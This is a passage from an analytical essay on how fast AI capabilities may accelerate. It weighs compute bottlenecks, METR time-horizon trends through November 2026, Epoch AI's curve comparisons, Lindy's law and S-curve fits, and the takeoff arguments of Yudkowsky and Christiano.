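| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | 330-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, growth keeps accelerating only if half of *λ* exceeds *β*. In the earlier example, with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, growth would therefore fade. If the elasticity is above 1, the original condition still applies.

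In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would largely answer the objection.

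The second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, extra AI researchers would add nothing without more computing power.

Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. The assumption also looks wrong for OpenAI, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

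Labour might replace computing power if better researchers chose their experiments more carefully or learned more from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against the second possibility. The Transformer's largest advantages appear only at large scale, so researchers limited to small experiments could overlook the changes that matter most.

OpenAI's recent use of computing power provides some evidence on the other side. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. It would have little reason to make that change if only a shortage of experiments were holding back its research. But the share may have started close to zero, and OpenAI didn't say how large it had become.

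Companies could provide much better evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how developers divide computing power among uses and how much of their research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

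Over several years, revenue from more capable AI could also pay for larger experiments. This could keep the feedback going even if labour can't replace computing power, but it could go only as fast as the supply of chips and data centres grew.

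## Whether the recent acceleration in AI capabilities has lasted

In November 2026, about two years after the first reasoning models appeared, AI's measured abilities were still improving at the faster pace. The evidence is strongest for software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is much weaker on whether progress sped up again after late 2025, as it should have if advances in AI had begun to speed up AI research. In this section, takeoff speed means how quickly AI's time horizon or its score on a composite index rises.

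### METR's estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fit the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, according to METR's page of current estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the data, had a time horizon of about an hour.

The later speed-up looked modest at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

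The speed-up looked larger after METR revised its tasks in January 2026. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Much of that change came from the revised tasks. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The models came out 29 months apart, so the average doubling time between them fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

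By spring, the new tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In a research note, METR (2026) judged that errors in these times had probably inflated the best models' horizons. Using one method, it estimated that the horizons should be about 30% lower, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, considered whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

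Kinniment and colleagues then added harder tasks, and in November they reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

| Published | Source | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 2025 | 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | METR | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
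| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | Recent public models, harder tasks | 3.6 months |

A 27-hour horizon is lower than this pace would suggest. If the horizon grows from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year, it doubles every 5.1 months, which is closer to the old pace than to the January estimate.

However, the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks. If testing Opus 4.5 on the harder tasks would have halved its estimate to 160 minutes, then growth to 27 hours would mean a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR reported. A cut of that size is within the range that METR gave in March. METR's fitted slope is therefore better evidence than a growth rate calculated across two sets of tasks, but the difference in tasks is a reason not to treat 3.6 months as precise.

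Forecasts made from single measurements have varied more than the trend. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 much too conservative, even though it gave a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. The November figure is only slightly above 24 hours. That may be because the tasks changed, or because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high.

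### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran the most careful public test for a speed-up. It used four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola.

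A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which meant fitting each curve to the early part of a data series, measuring its errors on later models, then adding one more observation to the early part and repeating. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as keeping only the models that set a record or only the main releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

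Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for these three. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. In terms of the five models described earlier, reasoning seems to have brought both a shock to the level and a shock to the growth rate.

By 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had improved quickly, and cross-validation doesn't correct for using that knowledge to decide which models get separate lines. The cause of the faster improvement is also uncertain, because within a few months companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computing power on each answer. Companies also moved their best efforts to reasoning models, which would have slowed progress on other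 models even if the older methods still had room to improve.

A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in slope unless it is large.

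Epoch AI could not choose confidently among the accelerating curves, because they differ too little over the period it could test. For example, if a measure grows by 2 doublings a year for 18 months and then by 4 doublings a year for another 18, the best-fitting quadratic, which accelerates steadily, stays within 0.3 doublings of the measure throughout those three years. If growth then continues at 4 doublings a year, the quadratic is 0.8 doublings higher after six more months, a factor of 1.7. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in a single good model's time horizon, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it. Two years after the end of the three-year period, the gap is 4.4 doublings, a factor of about 22.

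The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether progress has kept accelerating since. The broken line implies that the new slope will persist, while the quadratic implies that progress will be faster each year.

### A forecast that growth would slow

*METR Time Horizons*, posted in February 2026, predicted slope reversion, with the 3.5-month doubling time lengthening during 2026 and returning fully to seven months in 2027. Its reason was that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of the computing power used for training and that share triples every year, it reaches 90% in two years. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power for training, so any progress that depended on its rising share must slow.

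The post presented this as a best guess. It allowed that AI tools might instead speed up research enough to make progress accelerate, and that benchmarks might reach their ceiling without AI matching people's general capabilities. One reader replied that the slowdown might already have begun. When measured by the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than 50%, progress seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, but at a higher level. Task lengths at the 50% and 80% success rates had previously risen together, so their divergence could also mean that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates.

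By November 2026, METR's doubling time did not show the forecast slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months in the post. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but a trend fitted to several years of models responds slowly to a recent change. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months for half a year, the average doubling time over the whole period would rise only to 3.9 months.

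The forecast could also still come true by the end of 2027. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon to about 98 hours by then, and a 3.6-month one to about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work. METR should be able to detect this 3.4-fold difference if it can build and time tasks that long.

Fast growth could continue even if the post was right about reinforcement learning, because AI's help with research might begin to make up the difference just as reinforcement learning runs out of room to expand. To test the post's explanation as well as its date, forecasters would need to know what share of companies' computing power goes to reinforcement learning, and companies rarely publish that figure.

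### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second speed-up comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

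Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz reports that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, with no change in slope. Adding unreleased models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If part of the gain came from a jump, extrapolating from the 1.9 estimate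 would overstate future progress, because the jump from introducing a larger family for the first time wouldn't repeat every year.

METR found that AI probably caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the two estimates that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. But METR called the 80% a guess with substantial uncertainty and thought that other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI's large share would therefore apply to late 2026, when the faster trend had already lasted a year.

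The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by roughly the same factor only in late 2025. Each company's scores have followed an approximately straight line since its own change.

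That would also explain why the best available models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be after two successive doublings. OpenAI's models led after the first change and Anthropic's after the second. Anthropic's slope was somewhat steeper than OpenAI's both before and after the changes, so the combined slope could have risen a little when Anthropic took the lead, without any further speed-up at either company. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is compatible with this.

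METR had evidence that outsiders can't weigh against nostalgebraist's explanation. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from learning things that would help them move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was not decisive. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

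METR's own time horizons offer a rough check. Index scores have tended to rise linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a faster index should mean a proportionally shorter doubling time. METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. A speed-up of 1.9 would shorten that to about 47 days, and one of 1.4 to about 63. METR instead reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The new tasks, the exclusion of unreleased models and the lag in a fitted trend could each hide some acceleration, but the best-known public record gives no independent support for a second speed-up.

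### Whether the scale creates the acceleration

A measure can speed up because its units become easier to gain. Drew Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that extra minutes of task length are easier to gain between 2 and 30 minutes, because difficulty barely rises in that range.

The best models crossed this range between GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the tasks may have exaggerated progress in those years, including the beginning of the fast stretch. They can't explain the whole fast stretch, because horizons kept growing quickly above the flat range. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

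Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's graph almost exactly. So the growth METR recorded seems to reflect a steady gain in performance on its tasks, even if hours are a misleading unit over part of the range.

The same problem could return at longer horizons. The tasks they studied took people at most about 30 hours, and they warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply beyond that. If a 200-hour task is barely harder for AI than a 50-hour one, horizons could quadruple with little improvement in the models. Horizons could also stall while models kept improving, if the longest tasks require something that shorter ones do not. METR will need to check how difficulty changes each time it adds longer tasks.

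Lewis's objection that ability has no natural unit applies to the whole graph, but the difference between companies partly answers it. If the scale had caused the bend, each company's scores should have started rising faster at the same level. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's passed through similar levels without speeding up and then sped up a year later. Rescaling the shared axis cannot remove both bends, so something about the companies' progress must have changed. Lewis's objection still applies to the claim that either company's progress became exactly "twice" as fast.

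### Work that is harder to score

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks that a computer can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks, because training requires many quick, reliable grades. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

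These results measure how good AI judgement is, not how fast it is improving. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and if nobody finds any answer in a test useful, the test can't show progress until the answers become good enough. But the gap matters for a takeoff, because research requires people or AI systems to choose which questions to pursue. If judgement improves slowly, AI could keep getting faster at carrying out experiments while people still decide which ones to run.

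Naam finds that the length of task models could complete at 80% reliability in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. If real work were harder than test tasks by a constant factor, task lengths would have grown at the same rate in both. But four months is a short period, and employees may hand over more difficult work as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

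### A jump, a steeper slope or a feedback loop

A single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress is the least likely explanation for progress in software and mathematics. Reasoning models did bring a jump, but Epoch AI found faster progress after it, and two years later the doubling time METR measured was still about half the old one. A series of separate jumps could produce the same pattern, with reasoning first and larger models such as Mythos later. In that case, progress would continue at this rate only as long as companies kept finding changes of similar size.

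Slope persistence has the strongest support. It explains the steeper line in Epoch AI's test, METR's similar doubling times at the start and end of 2026, and the roughly straight lines that nostalgebraist describes after each company's change. The evidence is strong for progress on well-specified tasks up to late 2026, but weak for work that requires judgement. The persistence so far does not show what caused the acceleration. If the cause is reinforcement learning, the slope may still fall in 2027.

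The case for self-reinforcing growth rests mostly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment makes the possibility serious, but a single doubling in the speed of a company's progress does not show that its progress keeps accelerating. In a feedback loop, doubling times should keep shrinking, but METR's published estimates rose from 2.9 months in January to 3.6 in November.

That is only mild evidence against a loop, partly because the tasks changed and partly because a loop would be hard to detect at first. If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon doubles about 4.0 times in the first year, compared with 3.4 times at a constant rate. The horizon would then be only about 1.5 times longer than at the constant rate, well within the error of METR's estimates. After two years, it would be more than 17 times longer.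 If a loop began in late 2025, public time horizons might not show it clearly until well into 2027.

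## How long an unexplained trend should be expected to last

Forecasters disagree about why AI has improved faster since 2024, and the records are too short to show how long the faster pace will last. Someone who distrusts all the explanations still needs to estimate when the trend will end. One popular rule of thumb is that every exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve, or sigmoid. Another, Lindy's law, is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In this section, takeoff speed means how quickly AI's time horizon grows.

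Exponential growth will almost certainly flatten eventually, because nothing physical can keep doubling forever, but that fact alone can't be used to predict when. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so it is hard to infer the ceiling from past growth, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). For people who know nothing about the cause of a trend, he recommends Lindy's law.

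The law takes its name from a New York delicatessen and originally meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. According to the site Legal Evolution, a 1964 magazine article claimed that comedians who rationed their television appearances would have longer careers. In 1982 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot reversed the claim, arguing that the more appearances a comedian has made, the more will probably follow.

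### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott put the idea into a formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott assumed that an observer sees a thing at a random moment in its life. If a trend is *a* years old and will last *T* years in total, the share of its life that has passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that the share is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is the same number:

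chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t)

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age.

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. This matches the formula, which gives a 7/9, or 78%, chance that it lasts longer.

Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the chance of a trend lasting a very long time shrinks so slowly. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 9% chance of lasting another 70 years and a 1% chance of lasting another 700.

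*The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives a more general formula, in which a trend that has lasted *a* years has a (*a*/(*a* + *t*))^*c* chance of lasting at least *t* more, and its mean remaining life is *a*/(*c* − 1). Gott's formula is the case where *c* is 1. For a seven-year-old trend to have a mean remaining life of seven years, *c* would have to be 2, and the chance of it ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. So if such a trend is expected to last "about as long again", the chance of it ending within two years is 22% if the phrase describes the median and 40% if it describes the mean.

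Gott's formula implies that a trend's yearly risk of ending is 1 divided by its age in years, as the physicist Carlton Caves noted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The risk is about 14% a year for a seven-year-old trend and 1.4% for a 70-year-old one. In the two-regime model described earlier, the risk stays the same however long a regime has lasted. If AI trends had a constant risk and lasted three years on average, a trend of any age would have a 49% chance of ending within two years.

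Researchers can test which pattern a group follows if they have enough completed lifetimes. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes plotting how many members of the group survive to each age. If the risk is constant, the logarithm of the number of survivors falls in a straight line with age. Under a power law like Gott's, the line is straight only if age is on a logarithmic scale too. Extinctions of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and cattle, fit a constant risk, so Lindy's law isn't universal.

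Fast growth in national economies doesn't fit the law well either. Gott's formula would give an eight-year-old episode an even chance of reaching 16, but the episodes that Pritchett and Summers studied, all at least eight years long, had a median length of only about nine.

### Which trend to count

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The table applies Gott's formula to four trends as they stood in late 2026.

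| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within one year | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in computing since the Second World War | 80 years | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% |
| Faster AI progress since 2024 | 2 years | 33% | 50% |
| Still faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025 | 1 year | 50% | 67% |

The formula therefore gives a higher probability to continued progress than to progress continuing at its newest and fastest rate. Combining the second and third rows gives a 22% chance that AI progress ends within two years, a 28% chance that it continues at a different rate, and a 50% chance that it continues at the present rate.

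Alexander's own statement of the law favours the shorter ages, because under it the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed shape. METR's trend changed shape in 2024, when it became steeper, so by this definition it is about two years old. Alexander's figure of seven years suits the separate question of whether AI will keep improving at all.

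Gott's formula gives a chance that the present slope will end, but it doesn't indicate whether the next one will be steeper or shallower. If growth always fell back to its old rate, a forecaster two years into a fast stretch could expect two-thirds of the extra growth to remain after one more year and one-sixth after ten. This slow decline resembles long memory.

### Why age alone is a poor guide

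The main objection to the formula is to its assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment. Suppose every dog lives for exactly 12 years. In a group of dogs with evenly spread ages, half are under six and will live at least as long again, as the formula predicts. But a ten-year-old dog has no chance of reaching 20, and a one-year-old is certain to reach two. The formula's 50% chance is therefore correct across the group but wrong for any dog whose age we know.

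Caves (2008) shows in *Predicting future duration from present age* that this problem is general. Once the observer knows a thing's age, the forecast depends entirely on how long such things usually last. Gott's formula is correct only if, before learning the age, the observer thought the probability of a total life *T* was proportional to 1/*T*². Under that assumption, no length of time is typical, so the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

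In 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet on this, using six dogs that belonged to members of Caves's department and were more than ten years old. For each dog, Caves offered to bet $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, with two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula, the expected profit from accepting was $3,000, but he declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, so the formula applies only to the whole group or to a dog picked at random. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports more favourable tests. The formula gives a 95% chance that a thing's remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Of 312 national leaders in power on 27 May 1993 whose cases were settled ten years later, 295 (94.6%) left office within that range. But the top of the range is about 1,500 times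 the bottom, so this success is weak evidence about whether a two-year-old trend will last another two years.

Gott would not use the formula at a wedding, because guests come to see the beginning of a marriage. Similarly, people studying the newest AI trend noticed it because it had just begun, which is a reason to think the formula underestimates how long the faster slope will last. But a short stretch that attracts attention because it looks fast may be partly noise, in which case less of the apparent speedup is a trend that could last. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) objects more broadly to deriving precise probabilities from so little data.

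Knowledge of a mechanism should override the formula, as Gott, Caves and Alexander all accept in some form. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott used the election calendar, the two-term limit and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served another 2,795.

Forecasters know some comparable facts about AI. Longer training runs should stop adding to growth around 2027, and most investment forecasts show spending slowing in 2028. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown by 2027 because reinforcement learning would run out of room to expand. These dates are uncertain, but they are based on causes that researchers can check, whereas the formula's answer depends only on the trend's age.

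### Forecasts of levelling off and trends that levelled off

Solar power is the best-known case in which forecasters expected a slowdown too soon. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, which projected that annual installations would stay at about their current level. As actual installations grew, each new edition started from a higher level but still projected little growth.

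The 2018 edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook projected that yearly solar additions would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)). The 2025 edition projected average additions of between 540 and 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035 (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). The main scenario assumed only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it was not purely a forecast. But a review of the editions from 1993 to 2022 found that even the most progressive scenarios had greatly underestimated solar power, although projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate (pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025)).

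The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, it repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but the decline continued. Alexander notes that South Korea's rate may finally have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

Other trends did flatten when Lindy's law would have made that seem unlikely. The airspeed record had been rising for about 70 years by 1976, when it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and that record still stands. Lindy's law would have given a 3% chance of the rise stopping within two years, or 9% counting only from 1956, when the record jumped and then began to rise much faster. Processor clock speeds had been rising for 33 years when they stalled in 2004, which implies a 6% chance of stalling within two years.

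These examples can't show which rule is right more often, because people chose them for being striking. Counting failed forecasts is also unfair to those who expect a slowdown. If a trend grows for 20 years and then stops, people who forecast a slowdown each year can be wrong 20 times, while those who forecast growth can be wrong only once. The solar projections were poor mainly because forecasters kept the same assumption after years of evidence against it, and because the resulting errors were so large.

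### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

The most direct attempt to find a slowdown in METR's data came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that any inflection point, where an S-curve begins to bend towards its ceiling, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve

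horizon = C / (1 + e^(−r × (d − d₀)))

where *d* is a model's release date, *C* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *d₀* is the date of the inflection point. They placed that date at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. In minutes, those figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18.

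The comparison is weaker than it looks because Ge and colleagues judged both curves on the data they had used to fit them, a limitation they acknowledge. Their S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so when both are fitted to minimise the same error, the S-curve can hardly ever fit worse.

METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the S-curve minimises errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues compared the two curves by their errors in minutes, which they concede is not a fair test.

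Measuring errors in minutes also makes the early models almost irrelevant to the fit. A 20% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds about 900 times as much to the total squared error as a 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. Suppose an S-curve passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, with an inflection point in June 2025 and a ceiling of three and a half hours. It would give GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, which is too low by a factor of more than 30 but would add only about 2 to the mean squared error. Epoch AI avoided this problem by taking logarithms before fitting any curves.

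The ceiling of three and a half hours is an estimate, since Ge and colleagues don't state one. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* gives horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. The curve should therefore have been at about 100 minutes at the inflection point in June, and twice that is a little under three and a half hours.

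METR had published a higher figure before the paper appeared. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports that estimate, from December 2025, for a model that was not among the 15. The estimate's confidence interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it didn't rule out the ceiling. But on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, public models had reached 27 hours on harder tasks. The gap is too large for revisions to the tasks to explain, and the plateau this curve implied did not happen.

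METR cites this danger when explaining why it doesn't fit such curves. If growth has not yet visibly slowed, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible, and they presented their curve to show how fragile forecasts of it were, not as a firm forecast. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

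### Growth from a succession of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. They estimated that basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The resulting curve stayed close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and then flattened.

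The S-curve model's mean squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that used exponentials instead. The exponential version could have matched METR's simple exponential, which had an error of 340, by giving reasoning almost no weight. Its much larger error must therefore come partly from the fitting method, which targeted success on individual tasks instead of the horizon.

The forecast also proved too low. METR's original seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, reaches about six hours in June 2026. If basic abilities had nearly levelled off by then, further gains from reasoning could at most have doubled the horizon to about 12 hours, less than half of what METR reported in November.

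The more lasting contribution is a theorem about the product of several S-curves. If their inflection points are evenly spaced, the product keeps growing until the last curve levels off. Suppose four curves each grow 2.7-fold a year until they flatten. Their product at first grows about 55-fold a year. Growth slows to 20-fold a year after the first curve flattens, 7.4-fold after the second, and 2.7-fold after the third, then stops after the fourth. Growth stays steady only if a new curve starts each time an old one flattens.

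This explains how people can be right that each method of improving AI is running out and still be wrong that progress is about to slow. The explanation assumes that improvements multiply, which Ge and colleagues say needs much more testing. If the assumption is right, the speed-up since 2024 means that new sources of growth arrived faster than old ones ran out, or that the new ones produced faster growth.

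Aircraft engines went through a similar succession. Alexander counts three or four generations, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The speed record stopped rising when no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Neither an S-curve fitted to the last engine's speeds nor the age of the trend could have predicted that decision.

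## The assumptions inside published takeoff arguments

People who predict a fast or slow takeoff usually rely on a mechanism rather than on how long a trend has lasted. The mechanism implies that some quantity will keep its pace, return to an earlier pace or speed up. Six well-known arguments disagree about which quantities will follow each of these paths, and they also measure takeoff differently. Yudkowsky, Davidson and the AI Futures Project time it by what AI can do, while Christiano, Erdil, and Kapoor and his co-authors give more weight to AI's effects on the economy and society.

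### Yudkowsky's threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early argument for a fast takeoff in a 1996 essay. He supposed that each doubling of computing speed takes two years of research. If AI systems do the research and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. In the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used for time horizons, each doubling is also shorter than the last, but by much less.

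Yudkowsky long ago called his writing from that period obsolete, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) develops the same idea, that an AI able to improve its own design can use each gain in intelligence to find the next one. Human brains hardly changed while they produced all recorded growth, so on this view past growth rates stop applying once the minds doing the research improve too.

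In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.98 further improvements on average, the process dies out after about 50 improvements, but at 1.01 it can continue indefinitely. A small change near the threshold of 1 therefore has a huge effect, and growth below the threshold is little help in predicting growth above it.

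Yudkowsky states openly that the old rates will stop applying. But his 1996 calculation also assumes that each doubling will keep taking the same amount of work, even though ideas may get harder to find. In the research equation, the threshold is where *λ* equals *β*, and most estimates are too uncertain to show which side of it AI research is on.

One of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence is that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' but can do vastly more. This is a single case, and people also benefit from knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would be lethal, but their argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff.

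### Christiano's continuity

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) assumes that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many developers are competing to build useful systems, so they will use the worse one too. An AI that is almost good enough to take over research will already speed research up. Growth should therefore accelerate visibly over several years.

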